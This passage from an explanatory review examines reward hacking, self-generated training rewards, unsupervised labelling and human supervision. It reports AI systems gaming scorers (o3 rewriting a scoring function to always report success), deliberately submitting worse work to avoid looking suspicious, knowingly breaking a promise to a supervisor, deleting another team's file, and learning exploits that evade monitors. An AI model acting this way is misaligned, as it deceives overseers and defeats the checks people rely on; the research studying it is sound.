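In these experiments, only models specialised in mathematics improved with majority voting, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Rahman and colleagues also got one of Meta's Llama models to improve under majority voting by first training it on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning. It improved more if they had also given it extra mathematical text beforehand. But they had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so the later training, which used no answers, relied partly on earlier training that did.

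### Making the vote more reliable

Some researchers have tried to make it harder for a model to agree with itself when it is wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. In tests on three Qwen models, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes dropped sharply during training, but the accuracy of votes across rephrased questions stayed stable. Rephrasing should expose a model that responds to incidental details of the wording, but not one that gives the same answer to every question, because its answers to both versions would still agree.

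*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to answers the model reached with more confidence. In the paper's example, a wrong answer gets three of eight votes and the right answer gets two, but the right answer wins because the model was more confident in it. Together with a method for encouraging variety, the weighting raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 58.2% with ordinary voting to 62.2%. A Llama model improved on three of the tests and did slightly worse on the fourth. The weighting helps when confidence is a better guide to the right answer than the vote count, but it would do harm when a model is confidently wrong.

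Training on fewer problems also prevents collapse. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but exploited the reward with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model soon gave consistent answers to nearly all of them. There was then little reward left to gain, which may be why the model changed so little. Such a small training set suits a user adapting a model to a few questions, but not a developer who wants to keep improving it.

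He and colleagues use the time until collapse to predict which models are worth training further. Their seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers. They say this test requires no true answers. However, they define collapse as the step at which less than 1% of the rewards match those the true answers would give, so recognising it requires the true answers.

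### Why wrong votes can give the right update

Two other results from He and colleagues are hard to explain if training only sharpens the answers to each question. They trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. In another run, nearly all the votes on 32 training problems were wrong, yet the model still improved on AIME and AMC.

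Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the changes computed from a batch of questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. They found that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that question. A single wrong vote therefore has little effect, even on its own question. Wrong votes matter only if they push the model in the same direction across many questions.

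Suppose each of 100 questions pushes the model one unit north, and an error also pushes it three units east or west at random. The northward pushes add up to 100 units. The sideways pushes mostly cancel and typically leave about 30, so the model moves about 17 degrees off course. With 10,000 questions, the totals are 10,000 north and about 300 sideways, which is less than 2 degrees off course. But if every error pushes east, the model is 72 degrees off course however many questions there are.

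Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Updates vary with the choice of questions, so even two updates based on true answers to different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84. After correcting for this variation, the cosine between updates from votes and updates from true answers was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the update from votes still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

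To test the explanation, they started from the true rewards and reversed some of them on purpose. In one version they chose the rewards at random. In the other they followed a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right. The table shows the cosine with the update from true answers:

| Rewards reversed | At random | By the rule about length |
| --- | --- | --- |
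| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error. Reversing 30% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing about as many by the rule turned the update slightly away from the right direction.

If a reward r of 0 or 1 is randomly reversed with probability ε, its average value is r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε, which equals ε + (1 − 2ε)r. The added ε is the same for every answer, so it cancels when training compares answers with one another. The factor 1 − 2ε scales the average update. At ε = 0.3, the update keeps its direction and has 40% of its original size.

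Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of answers in this test and had a cosine of 0.997. Confidence rewards did slightly worse because they favour the same kind of answer on every question. The self-certainty reward had a cosine of 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for length. A reward for length alone had a cosine of −0.42.

Rahman and colleagues provide some independent support. They replaced the true answers to some problems with the model's most common wrong answers. Qwen models continued to improve on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, but Llama models, and a Qwen model on graph problems, did worse once half the answers were wrong.

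### From good updates to a bad model

Wilson and colleagues' finding is the best evidence that a model can learn from its own votes, and it explains why the early gains match those from true answers. The finding is consistent with the later collapse, because Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only about 20 steps. Rahman and colleagues saw the collapse on science problems after 500 steps, and the most stable runs by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000.

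The errors at different steps were also slightly correlated. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of any two steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. If that average held and every error had size 1, the errors of 1,000 steps would add up to about 176, instead of 32 if they were unrelated. But the updates from true answers had an average cosine of 0.40 between steps, so the useful part would grow even faster. A slow build-up of errors therefore seems unlikely to cause the collapse alone.

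A more likely cause is that the errors become more alike as the model changes. Wrong votes are scattered at the start because the model makes different mistakes on different questions. If a model came to give the same answer to every question, every wrong vote would be the same mistake. Sharpening also leaves the model less to learn from questions it already answers consistently. This explanation fits both sets of results, but Wilson and colleagues didn't follow their models far enough to test it. They note that the model trained on votes became much less certain in its choice of tokens after step 15, but they don't examine that stage.

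Training on true answers was already ahead of training on votes after 20 steps. On 500 test problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes therefore mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more reliably, as expected from sharpening.

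Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated rewards to fail when many questions lead a model to the same mistake, such as a widespread misconception. But the model cannot measure the resulting error in an update from its votes alone, because that error is the difference between the update based on votes and the update based on true answers.

### Labels that predict one another

Agreement can also replace human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels that make sense together according to a model that has so far only learned to predict text. Their method resembles contrast-consistent search, but it uses the model's predictions instead of reading its activations. It maximises

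U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

Here xᵢ is an example, such as a claim, and yᵢ is its label, such as "true". The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the other labelled examples, and α sets its weight. The second term penalises pairs of labels that break a rule supplied by the researchers, such as that two different answers to a question cannot both be true.

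Suppose there are four claims, two for each of two questions. If the labels mark which claims are correct, the model may recognise the pattern and give each label a probability of 0.9, for a total log probability of −0.42. If the labels are arbitrary, it can only give each a probability of 0.5, for a total of −2.77. Labels that mark every claim as true would be even easier to predict. At a probability of 0.99 each, their total is −0.04, but they contradict each other on both questions.

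This rule allows calling every claim false, which would be just as predictable. The search may avoid that result because it starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and occasionally accepting one that lowers it.

The method did well on three standard tasks. Models trained on its labels matched models trained on the correct labels at judging solutions to school mathematics problems and at spotting common misconceptions. They beat models trained on human workers' labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The researchers scored this last task against the majority opinion of four people, while each human training label came from one person. The method therefore came closer than one person's labels did to a human consensus, which was still the standard for success.

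Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a task that people find hard, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. The method was right 80% of the time, the same as when trained on correct labels, while people were right 60% of the time. They then used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant scored about the same on average as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. The scores came from the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus.

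Wen and colleagues designed one test so that the method would fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". When choosing the better of two poems, the method did no better than guessing. Someone who wanted well-written poems would have given it the same poems and the same instruction, so the input didn't show which preference to apply. Model size also matters. On common misconceptions, the method matched correct labels with a Llama model of 70 billion weights but fell moderately short with one of 8 billion.

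*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the successes. The method has an inductive bias towards sets of labels that a pretrained model can describe easily. The paper argues that pretrained models are the best available source for such a bias because they have learned from the most data. It adds that although this stage uses no labels, "the overall method is semi-supervised" when pretraining is included. The people who wrote the pretraining text supplied much of the human judgement that the method seems to do without.

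Later tests were less favourable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested methods on the political statements discussed earlier, on datasets in which one label was much more common than the other, and on questions of value with no correct answer. Some methods became less accurate on the unbalanced datasets, and the methods were often overconfident on the questions of value. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because they used idealised data. It also warns that "failures could happen silently" when nobody has the correct labels.

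### Scoring each step of a solution

A model can also judge the steps of a solution instead of voting on the final answer. A process reward model is a program that scores each step, and people usually have to label many steps to train one. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, replaced those labels with a language model's own probabilities. They write a plus after each step that they assume is correct and a minus after the first one that they assume is wrong. If the first mistake is at step j, the score is

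S(j) = log p₁⁺ + … + log pⱼ₋₁⁺ + log pⱼ⁻,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the language model gives to a plus and a minus. If it gives 0.95 to a plus after step 1 and 0.7 to a minus after step 2, placing the first mistake at step 2 scores −0.41. Gadetsky and colleagues score many solutions together, so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples, and train a process reward model to find the positions with the highest total.

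This objective could also be exploited. Marking the first mistake at the same position in every solution could make the total very high, regardless of where the mistakes really were. The researchers added a correction for this.

With the correction, the scorer was better at finding the first mistake in a solution than the same language model judging each solution separately. On a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, it scored 58.3 on the easiest set of problems, compared with 49.8 for the model, and 39.8 on the hardest, compared with 26.6. It was also as good as a scorer trained on human labels at choosing the best of eight solutions. Both chose correct answers about 60% of the time, and perfect choices would have given 69%.

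The scorer trained on human labels did worse than the unsupervised scorer as a reward for training other models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to exploit it in fewer than 50 training steps. Gadetsky and colleagues saw no sign of this when they trained two mathematical models with the unsupervised scorer. The smaller of these averaged 47.3% on three tests after that training, compared with 43.2% after training on correct final answers. Human labels therefore don't guarantee a reward that is harder to exploit, though Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference. Unlike majority voting, the unsupervised scorer examines the steps of each solution, so a model cannot raise its reward simply by giving the same answer every time.

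The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited both scorers. For the runs where this happened, Gadetsky and colleagues report the accuracy of the last version saved before the exploit began. Choosing the version with the highest reward would have favoured a later one, because exploiting a scorer raises the reward.

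## Whether a model that understands the designer's intention can tell the difference

The agent in CoastRunners had only the screen and the points to learn from. A language model has learned from text in which people explain what they want, complain about loopholes and argue over what counts as cheating. If someone described the boat race to such a model, it would probably work out that racers try to finish, even if the description mentioned only points. Because it has this evidence about designers, the model can often recognise an exploit without being told. This is the main objection to the central argument.

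To recognise an exploit, a model needs at least two abilities. Its network has to represent the difference between solutions the designer intended and unintended ones, and the model has to report that difference when asked. To avoid the exploit, it also has to act on the difference even when the unintended solution scores higher. A salesman, for example, may know that a bonus scheme rewards useless sales and admit it to a colleague, but still make the sales.

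### The hope for human concepts

When supervised and reinforcement learning still dominated the field, many AI researchers expected progress in unsupervised learning to solve much of this problem. A program that learned from raw data might discover the concepts people use, and people could then use those concepts to tell it what they wanted. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this a very reasonable hypothesis. He was not persuaded that it was much more likely than not, however, and he advised safety researchers not to rely on it.

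One of Christiano's reasons was that nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like. The hope required the learned concepts to be precise enough, close enough to human ones and in the right format to serve as commands, and he found these assumptions vague. His best guess was that future methods would resemble existing ones, which were good at predicting data. He also thought designers might still need feedback to get useful behaviour out of what a program had learned, in which case the problems of feedback would remain. Researchers could also experiment with existing methods straight away.

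Christiano gave the example of a program that recognises which scenes contain humans. If it learns from people's labels, a more capable version should get better at predicting the labels, including the wrong ones. The hope was that an unsupervised program would learn which scenes "really" contain humans and so avoid the labeller's mistakes. He thought the difference would matter more for messier concepts, such as "good" or what a particular person wants.

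Language models have since settled part of this question. They learn mostly by predicting text, much as Christiano guessed, and they understand ordinary instructions on a wide range of subjects. This is close to what he expected, which was that future systems would quickly learn the meaning of a new word. He was also right about feedback, which developers still need to turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. The models have acquired many human concepts, but rewards still influence how they use those concepts.

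### Representing and reporting

Models' activations provide some evidence about what they represent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarises Anthropic's findings on two of its models. A monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, the process that scores a model's outputs, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from hard-to-exploit ones, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers altered the activations to weaken the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

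The last result shows that the model used this representation. But a model can know where a grader can be fooled, and use that knowledge to exploit it, without any idea of what the designer wanted. Asking the model what the designer wanted gives better evidence of whether it knows.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, exploited the automatic scoring of programming tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had set the tasks. One asked for a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 wrote a program that found and returned the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated. The program also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip, so it appeared to run almost instantly. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

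After one such exploit, METR asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks where it had exploited the scorer, it reliably answered that its actions matched what users wanted. If the question alone had prompted the "no" by hinting that something was wrong, o3 should have given the same answer on every task. The "yes" answers show that o3 did not recognise every exploit, or that it treated some tasks as games in which tricks are allowed. METR considers the second explanation possible, especially for cybersecurity tasks, where models are expected to hack.

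o3's answer afterwards does not prove that it had made the distinction when it chose the exploit. Text that models write before acting is more informative. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model would have had no reason to hide its use of the answers if it had seen nothing wrong with using them.

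Other written reasoning is harder to interpret. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a MIRI survey, quotes Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of exploits in one set of tests came with an explicit rationale. Thaman thinks this suggests that models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving. The models may have misjudged the task or been making excuses.

Models can also recognise exploits in other models' work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat by writing the test answers into their code or editing the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting this in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. METR's monitor, also a language model, was less reliable. On one set of runs it found two exploits that a search for unusually high scores had missed,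 but it missed one that the search had found. It also raised many false alarms, so people had to review what it flagged.

### Acting on the difference

METR then tested whether instructions would stop o3 from exploiting the scorer. It chose a task on which o3 often did so, added a sentence or two to the prompt, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reprints the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned an exploit |
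| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The versions differ by at most five runs out of 20, which is too little to tell which wording works best, but o3 usually planned an exploit whatever the wording. In Hoang's chess test, by contrast, a three-sentence definition of "own ability" stopped Astra from using an engine.

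o3 did not cheat often overall. METR found exploits in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. It suggests that o3 cheated more on the second set because it could see the entire scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. People who attempted METR's tasks earned money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who used an exploit of this kind. It adds that people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

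In a larger experiment, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and found that instructions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successful results involved cheating, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. A second prompt told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the answer. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test.

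A model can keep choosing exploits that it recognises because reinforcement learning uses only the reward. Suppose a model recognises an exploit every time and uses it in 1% of attempts. The exploit always gets a reward of 1, while honest attempts at the same hard task average 0.3 and do not improve. Under the update rule for majority-vote training, with β = 1 and each strategy's average reward as r, the exploit's share rises to 25% after five rounds and 92% after ten. The calculation doesn't include the model's judgement of the exploit, so training can't distinguish exploits from honest solutions even when the model can.

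### Training that favoured the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow its grader rather than its users. Ordinary tests can't show this, because following either one leads to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

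For each comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how a model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then counted how often each copy used single quotation marks. If the first copy does so 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties should have a gap of about zero.

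If the documents had described only the grader's preference, it would have been unclear why a model followed it. In early trials, models inferred that other parties, including users, shared whatever preference the documents described, so the model might have been trying to please users.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They tested three coding habits and compared the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, with invented EU laws. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed much less.

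They then replaced the coding habits with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
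| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, it wrote that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but that its grader usually checks whether the tests pass. It then wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and used the tool anyway. The model therefore represented the designer's wishes and acted against them. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

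To check their method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method usually identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on programming tests. The average gap on one coding habit rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

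The results on o3 come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and in two of the four main coding tests the rise was small or uncertain. Fine-tuning on the documents might have changed the models in other ways. The documents might also have made one party's wishes more convincing than another's, though that would not easily explain a rise between versions. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a gap of zero on a new model could simply mean that the method had failed. Because these versions had no safety training, the results do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

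### Lower cheating rates in late 2026

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less in some tests. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often agents cheat to complete "ordinary tasks". *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each of 20 models faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

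| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but even 7.8% is well below the figure for Opus 5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on these exact scenarios. It says it pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private tests to developers.

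A low rate of cheating in one set of tests does not guarantee a low rate in another. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for one of DeepSeek's R1 models. According to Rogero, Thaman also found that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may do so on harder variants. METR estimated that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a different test. Small changes to a familiar task can also affect a model's behavior, as the different wordings of Hoang's chess test showed.

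Agents are also more likely to cheat after they see a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

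Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. These agents had been told that the solution was unacceptable, so their behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what the designer would accept. That explanation is more plausible when the cheat was accepted, because an agent could reasonably take this as evidence that the designer does not mind.

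### Better intentions or better hiding

A plausible explanation for the lower rates is that developers have become better at training models to act on their understanding of what designers want. Newer models may also understand designers better, but that can account for only part of the improvement, because o3 already recognised some of its exploits in 2025 and used them anyway.

Some results support this. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Opus 4.6 on tasks that had no honest solution:

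| Task and prompt | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible programming problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

On the screen tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more when the prompt told it not to, while the newer Mythos Preview almost stopped. Mythos Preview still cheated on a fifth of the programming problems, where it had no legitimate way to score, despite being told not to.

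The other explanation is that models have learned which exploits get caught. METR warns that this could happen if developers penalise a model for exploits that a monitor detects. Suppose an undetected exploit earns 1 and a detected one earns −1. A blatant exploit that the monitor catches 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average, while a subtle one that it catches 5% of the time earns 0.9. If honest attempts earn 0.3, training will discourage the blatant exploit and encourage the subtle one, and the measured rate of cheating will fall. METR cites OpenAI research in which training against exploits sometimes led models to cheat in ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. METR suggests using detected exploits to repair the scoring instead of penalising the model.

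A low rate of misbehavior can be misleading. Højmark and colleagues' late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and a tester who saw only that result might have called it fairly honest. Kouremetis's stricter prompts are ambiguous in the same way, because the warning that cheating meant automatic failure stated what the designer wanted but also changed what the models could expect to gain.

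The second explanation does not fit all the evidence either. In Kouremetis's experiment, the new kinds of cheating did not make up for the decline in the old ones, at least among the cases that the audit found. Vaid's agents often copied cheats that a reviewer had already caught, which is a poor way to avoid detection. Both processes may have lowered the rates, in proportions that could differ between developers. The rates alone can't separate them, because a model that follows its designer and a model that follows its grader behave the same wherever the grader catches every exploit. Testing the newest models with changed beliefs about their graders would help, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure that their method will keep working. A more capable model might notice that the belief was implanted and hide how it would otherwise behave.

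### Whether human text is supervision

o3 worked on METR's tasks without supervision, yet it could tell that one of its solutions was not what the user wanted. A system working without supervision can therefore sometimes tell an exploit from a legitimate solution.

The argument still holds in its more careful version, which counts a system's prior knowledge as part of its evidence. A language model starts with a great deal of relevant knowledge because its training text includes code reviews, exam rules and arguments about whether a trick was fair, in which people judged solutions to other problems. Nobody wrote these texts to supervise the model, but they supply some of the information a supervisor would. Developers usually add human feedback and written rules, which may also have influenced o3's answers. The late version of o3 that called its own plan deception had received no safety training,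 so its ability to recognize the deception probably came partly from the training text, although the researchers' documents had also drawn its attention to honesty.

Counting every source of information about human aims as supervision may seem to make the argument trivial, since it would then show only that a system can't identify an aim it has no information about. But the argument also implies that a high score can't supply the missing information, which people overlook when they trust a proxy because it keeps improving. And it predicts that a model trained on a lot of human writing will go wrong where a designer wants something that other people's writing doesn't reveal. The method that learned labels from a model's own predictions failed in this way when the imagined user liked poems about the sun.

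A language model can use what people have written about games to estimate how often designers who reward points want something else. Suppose 95 out of 100 designers who reward points in a boat race want the boat to finish. A model that steers for the finish will satisfy those 95, while an agent that circles the lagoon for points will satisfy the other five. The model will still fail those five, because it can't learn from any amount of general text which designer it is working for.

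## What human supervision adds and where it fails

Human supervision gives a model evidence about the intended aim that comes from a person's judgement rather than from the stated objective. A designer could tell the model in one sentence whether the boat should finish the race. The designer's reaction to a video of the boat circling the lagoon is also evidence because, unlike the game's points, it depends on what the designer wants.

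People can supply this evidence in several ways:

| Form of supervision | What a person does in the boat race | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Marks recorded runs as good or bad | Situations that no recorded run contains |
| Demonstrations | Steers the boat | The reasons for the steering, and anything better than it |
| Comparisons | Picks the better of two runs | How much better it is |
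| Occasional careful checks | Studies a few runs with no time limit | Rare faults |
| Inspection | Examines what the network responds to on the screen | Faults that the person can't recognise inside the network |

The first four are ways to judge what the system does. Inspection can also reveal that the system reached the right answer for the wrong reason, as when researchers found that a model was matching chest X-rays by their printed text.

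### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. For example, the house robot's only evidence about the shower comes from a sensor that the water has short-circuited. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

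They assume that errors depend on the state the agent is in when it receives the information, not on the state the information is about. Some states may be known to be safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt. An agent that can reach every state can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one from a known safe state or from more than 2q states. The second condition works by majority vote. If q is 2 and the agent observes a reward from five states, at least three of the observations are correct, so the majority value is the true reward.

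A small example compares the two kinds of feedback. There are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent observes a reward of 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. With ordinary feedback, it observes each reward only from the state itself. With decoupled feedback, it observes both rewards from both states. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt to produce these observations:

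| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | State 2 | Both |
| 0 and 1 | Neither | Neither |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |
| 1 and 1 | State 1 | Both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, ordinary feedback leaves three possibilities, while decoupled feedback leaves only the one in the second row. The agent was lucky that its two sources agreed. If they had disagreed, it could not have told which was wrong, so the theorem requires at least three sources when one may be corrupt.

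Under these conditions, the average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero over time, whereas no such guarantee was possible under the no-free-lunch theorem. The proof's upper limit on the learning time is finite but enormous, at about 328 billion steps for 25 states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states. The limit is so high because the proof uses an agent that wanders at random, so a sensible agent should need far fewer steps.

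Demonstrations may not meet the conditions, because a person's actions mostly give information about nearby states. In one example from the paper, a person keeps trying to leave state 2 and succeeds half the time. The agent's sensors misread the person's actions there, so the agent sees someone who keeps trying to stay and fails half the time. Both explanations fit the observations, so an agent that considers faulty sensors unlikely will conclude that the person prefers state 2, and will stay there. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values, or careful evaluations made in a laboratory, are more likely to meet the conditions, because they can describe any state from many places or from a safe one.

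The theorem suits faulty sensors better than mistaken people, because more observations help only if their errors differ. A supervisor who wrongly believes the boat should collect points will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent is.

### How few labels can be enough

Suppose two solutions score equally on the stated objective but disagree on a fraction d of cases. The probability that n correct labels on randomly chosen cases all fail to distinguish them is (1 − d)ⁿ. If the solutions disagree on 10% of cases, 100 labels fail about 0.003% of the time. If they disagree on 0.1%, 100 labels fail about 90% of the time. In the warehouse where every fragile parcel has both a printed label and red tape, d is zero, so no number of ordinary parcels would distinguish the solutions.

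A few labels can help a lot when the wrong solutions make frequent errors. An earlier study had found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models were good at separating the factors behind an image, such as an object's shape and position. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) labelled these factors in 100 or 1,000 images and used the labels to choose among models trained without any. The 100 labelled images made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data, depending on the data set.

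Scores calculated from 100 labelled images generally agreed well with scores from a separate test on 10,000 for two of the three measures the researchers tried. The third measure was less reliable because it has to train a classifier, and in one data set the classifier had to tell apart 183 types of object. Imprecise or incomplete labels also worked, whether the researchers rounded each factor to at most five values, gave each label a 10% chance of being random, or labelled only two of the factors. They recommend labelling many factors roughly rather than a few precisely. Using the labels during training, and not only to choose among finished models, gave still better results.

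The impossibility theorem does not apply here because the labels supply the missing information. If a rectangle is one unit above average in both width and height, a network that has learned those factors outputs 1 and 1, while one that has learned size and shape outputs about 1.41 and 0. The designer can use the label to choose between them. But a person first had to decide to label width and height. The labelling errors in the experiment were also random, and a labeller who consistently confused two factors could cause the designer to choose the wrong model.

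Labels can also supplement the self-generated rewards that eventually make models worse. *TraPO* (2025) gives a model true answers to some problems and rewards it for agreeing with itself on the rest. With 10% of the labels, it performed nearly as well as full supervision. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) examines which problems to send to a human labeller when the budget is limited, because many labels would only confirm what the model already gets right.

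### The stated reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward has already supplied some supervision, since the choice of reward reflects what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated reward as evidence about the aim instead of a definition of it. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good results in the training environment:

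P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true reward a robot would earn on average in training if it followed the stated reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

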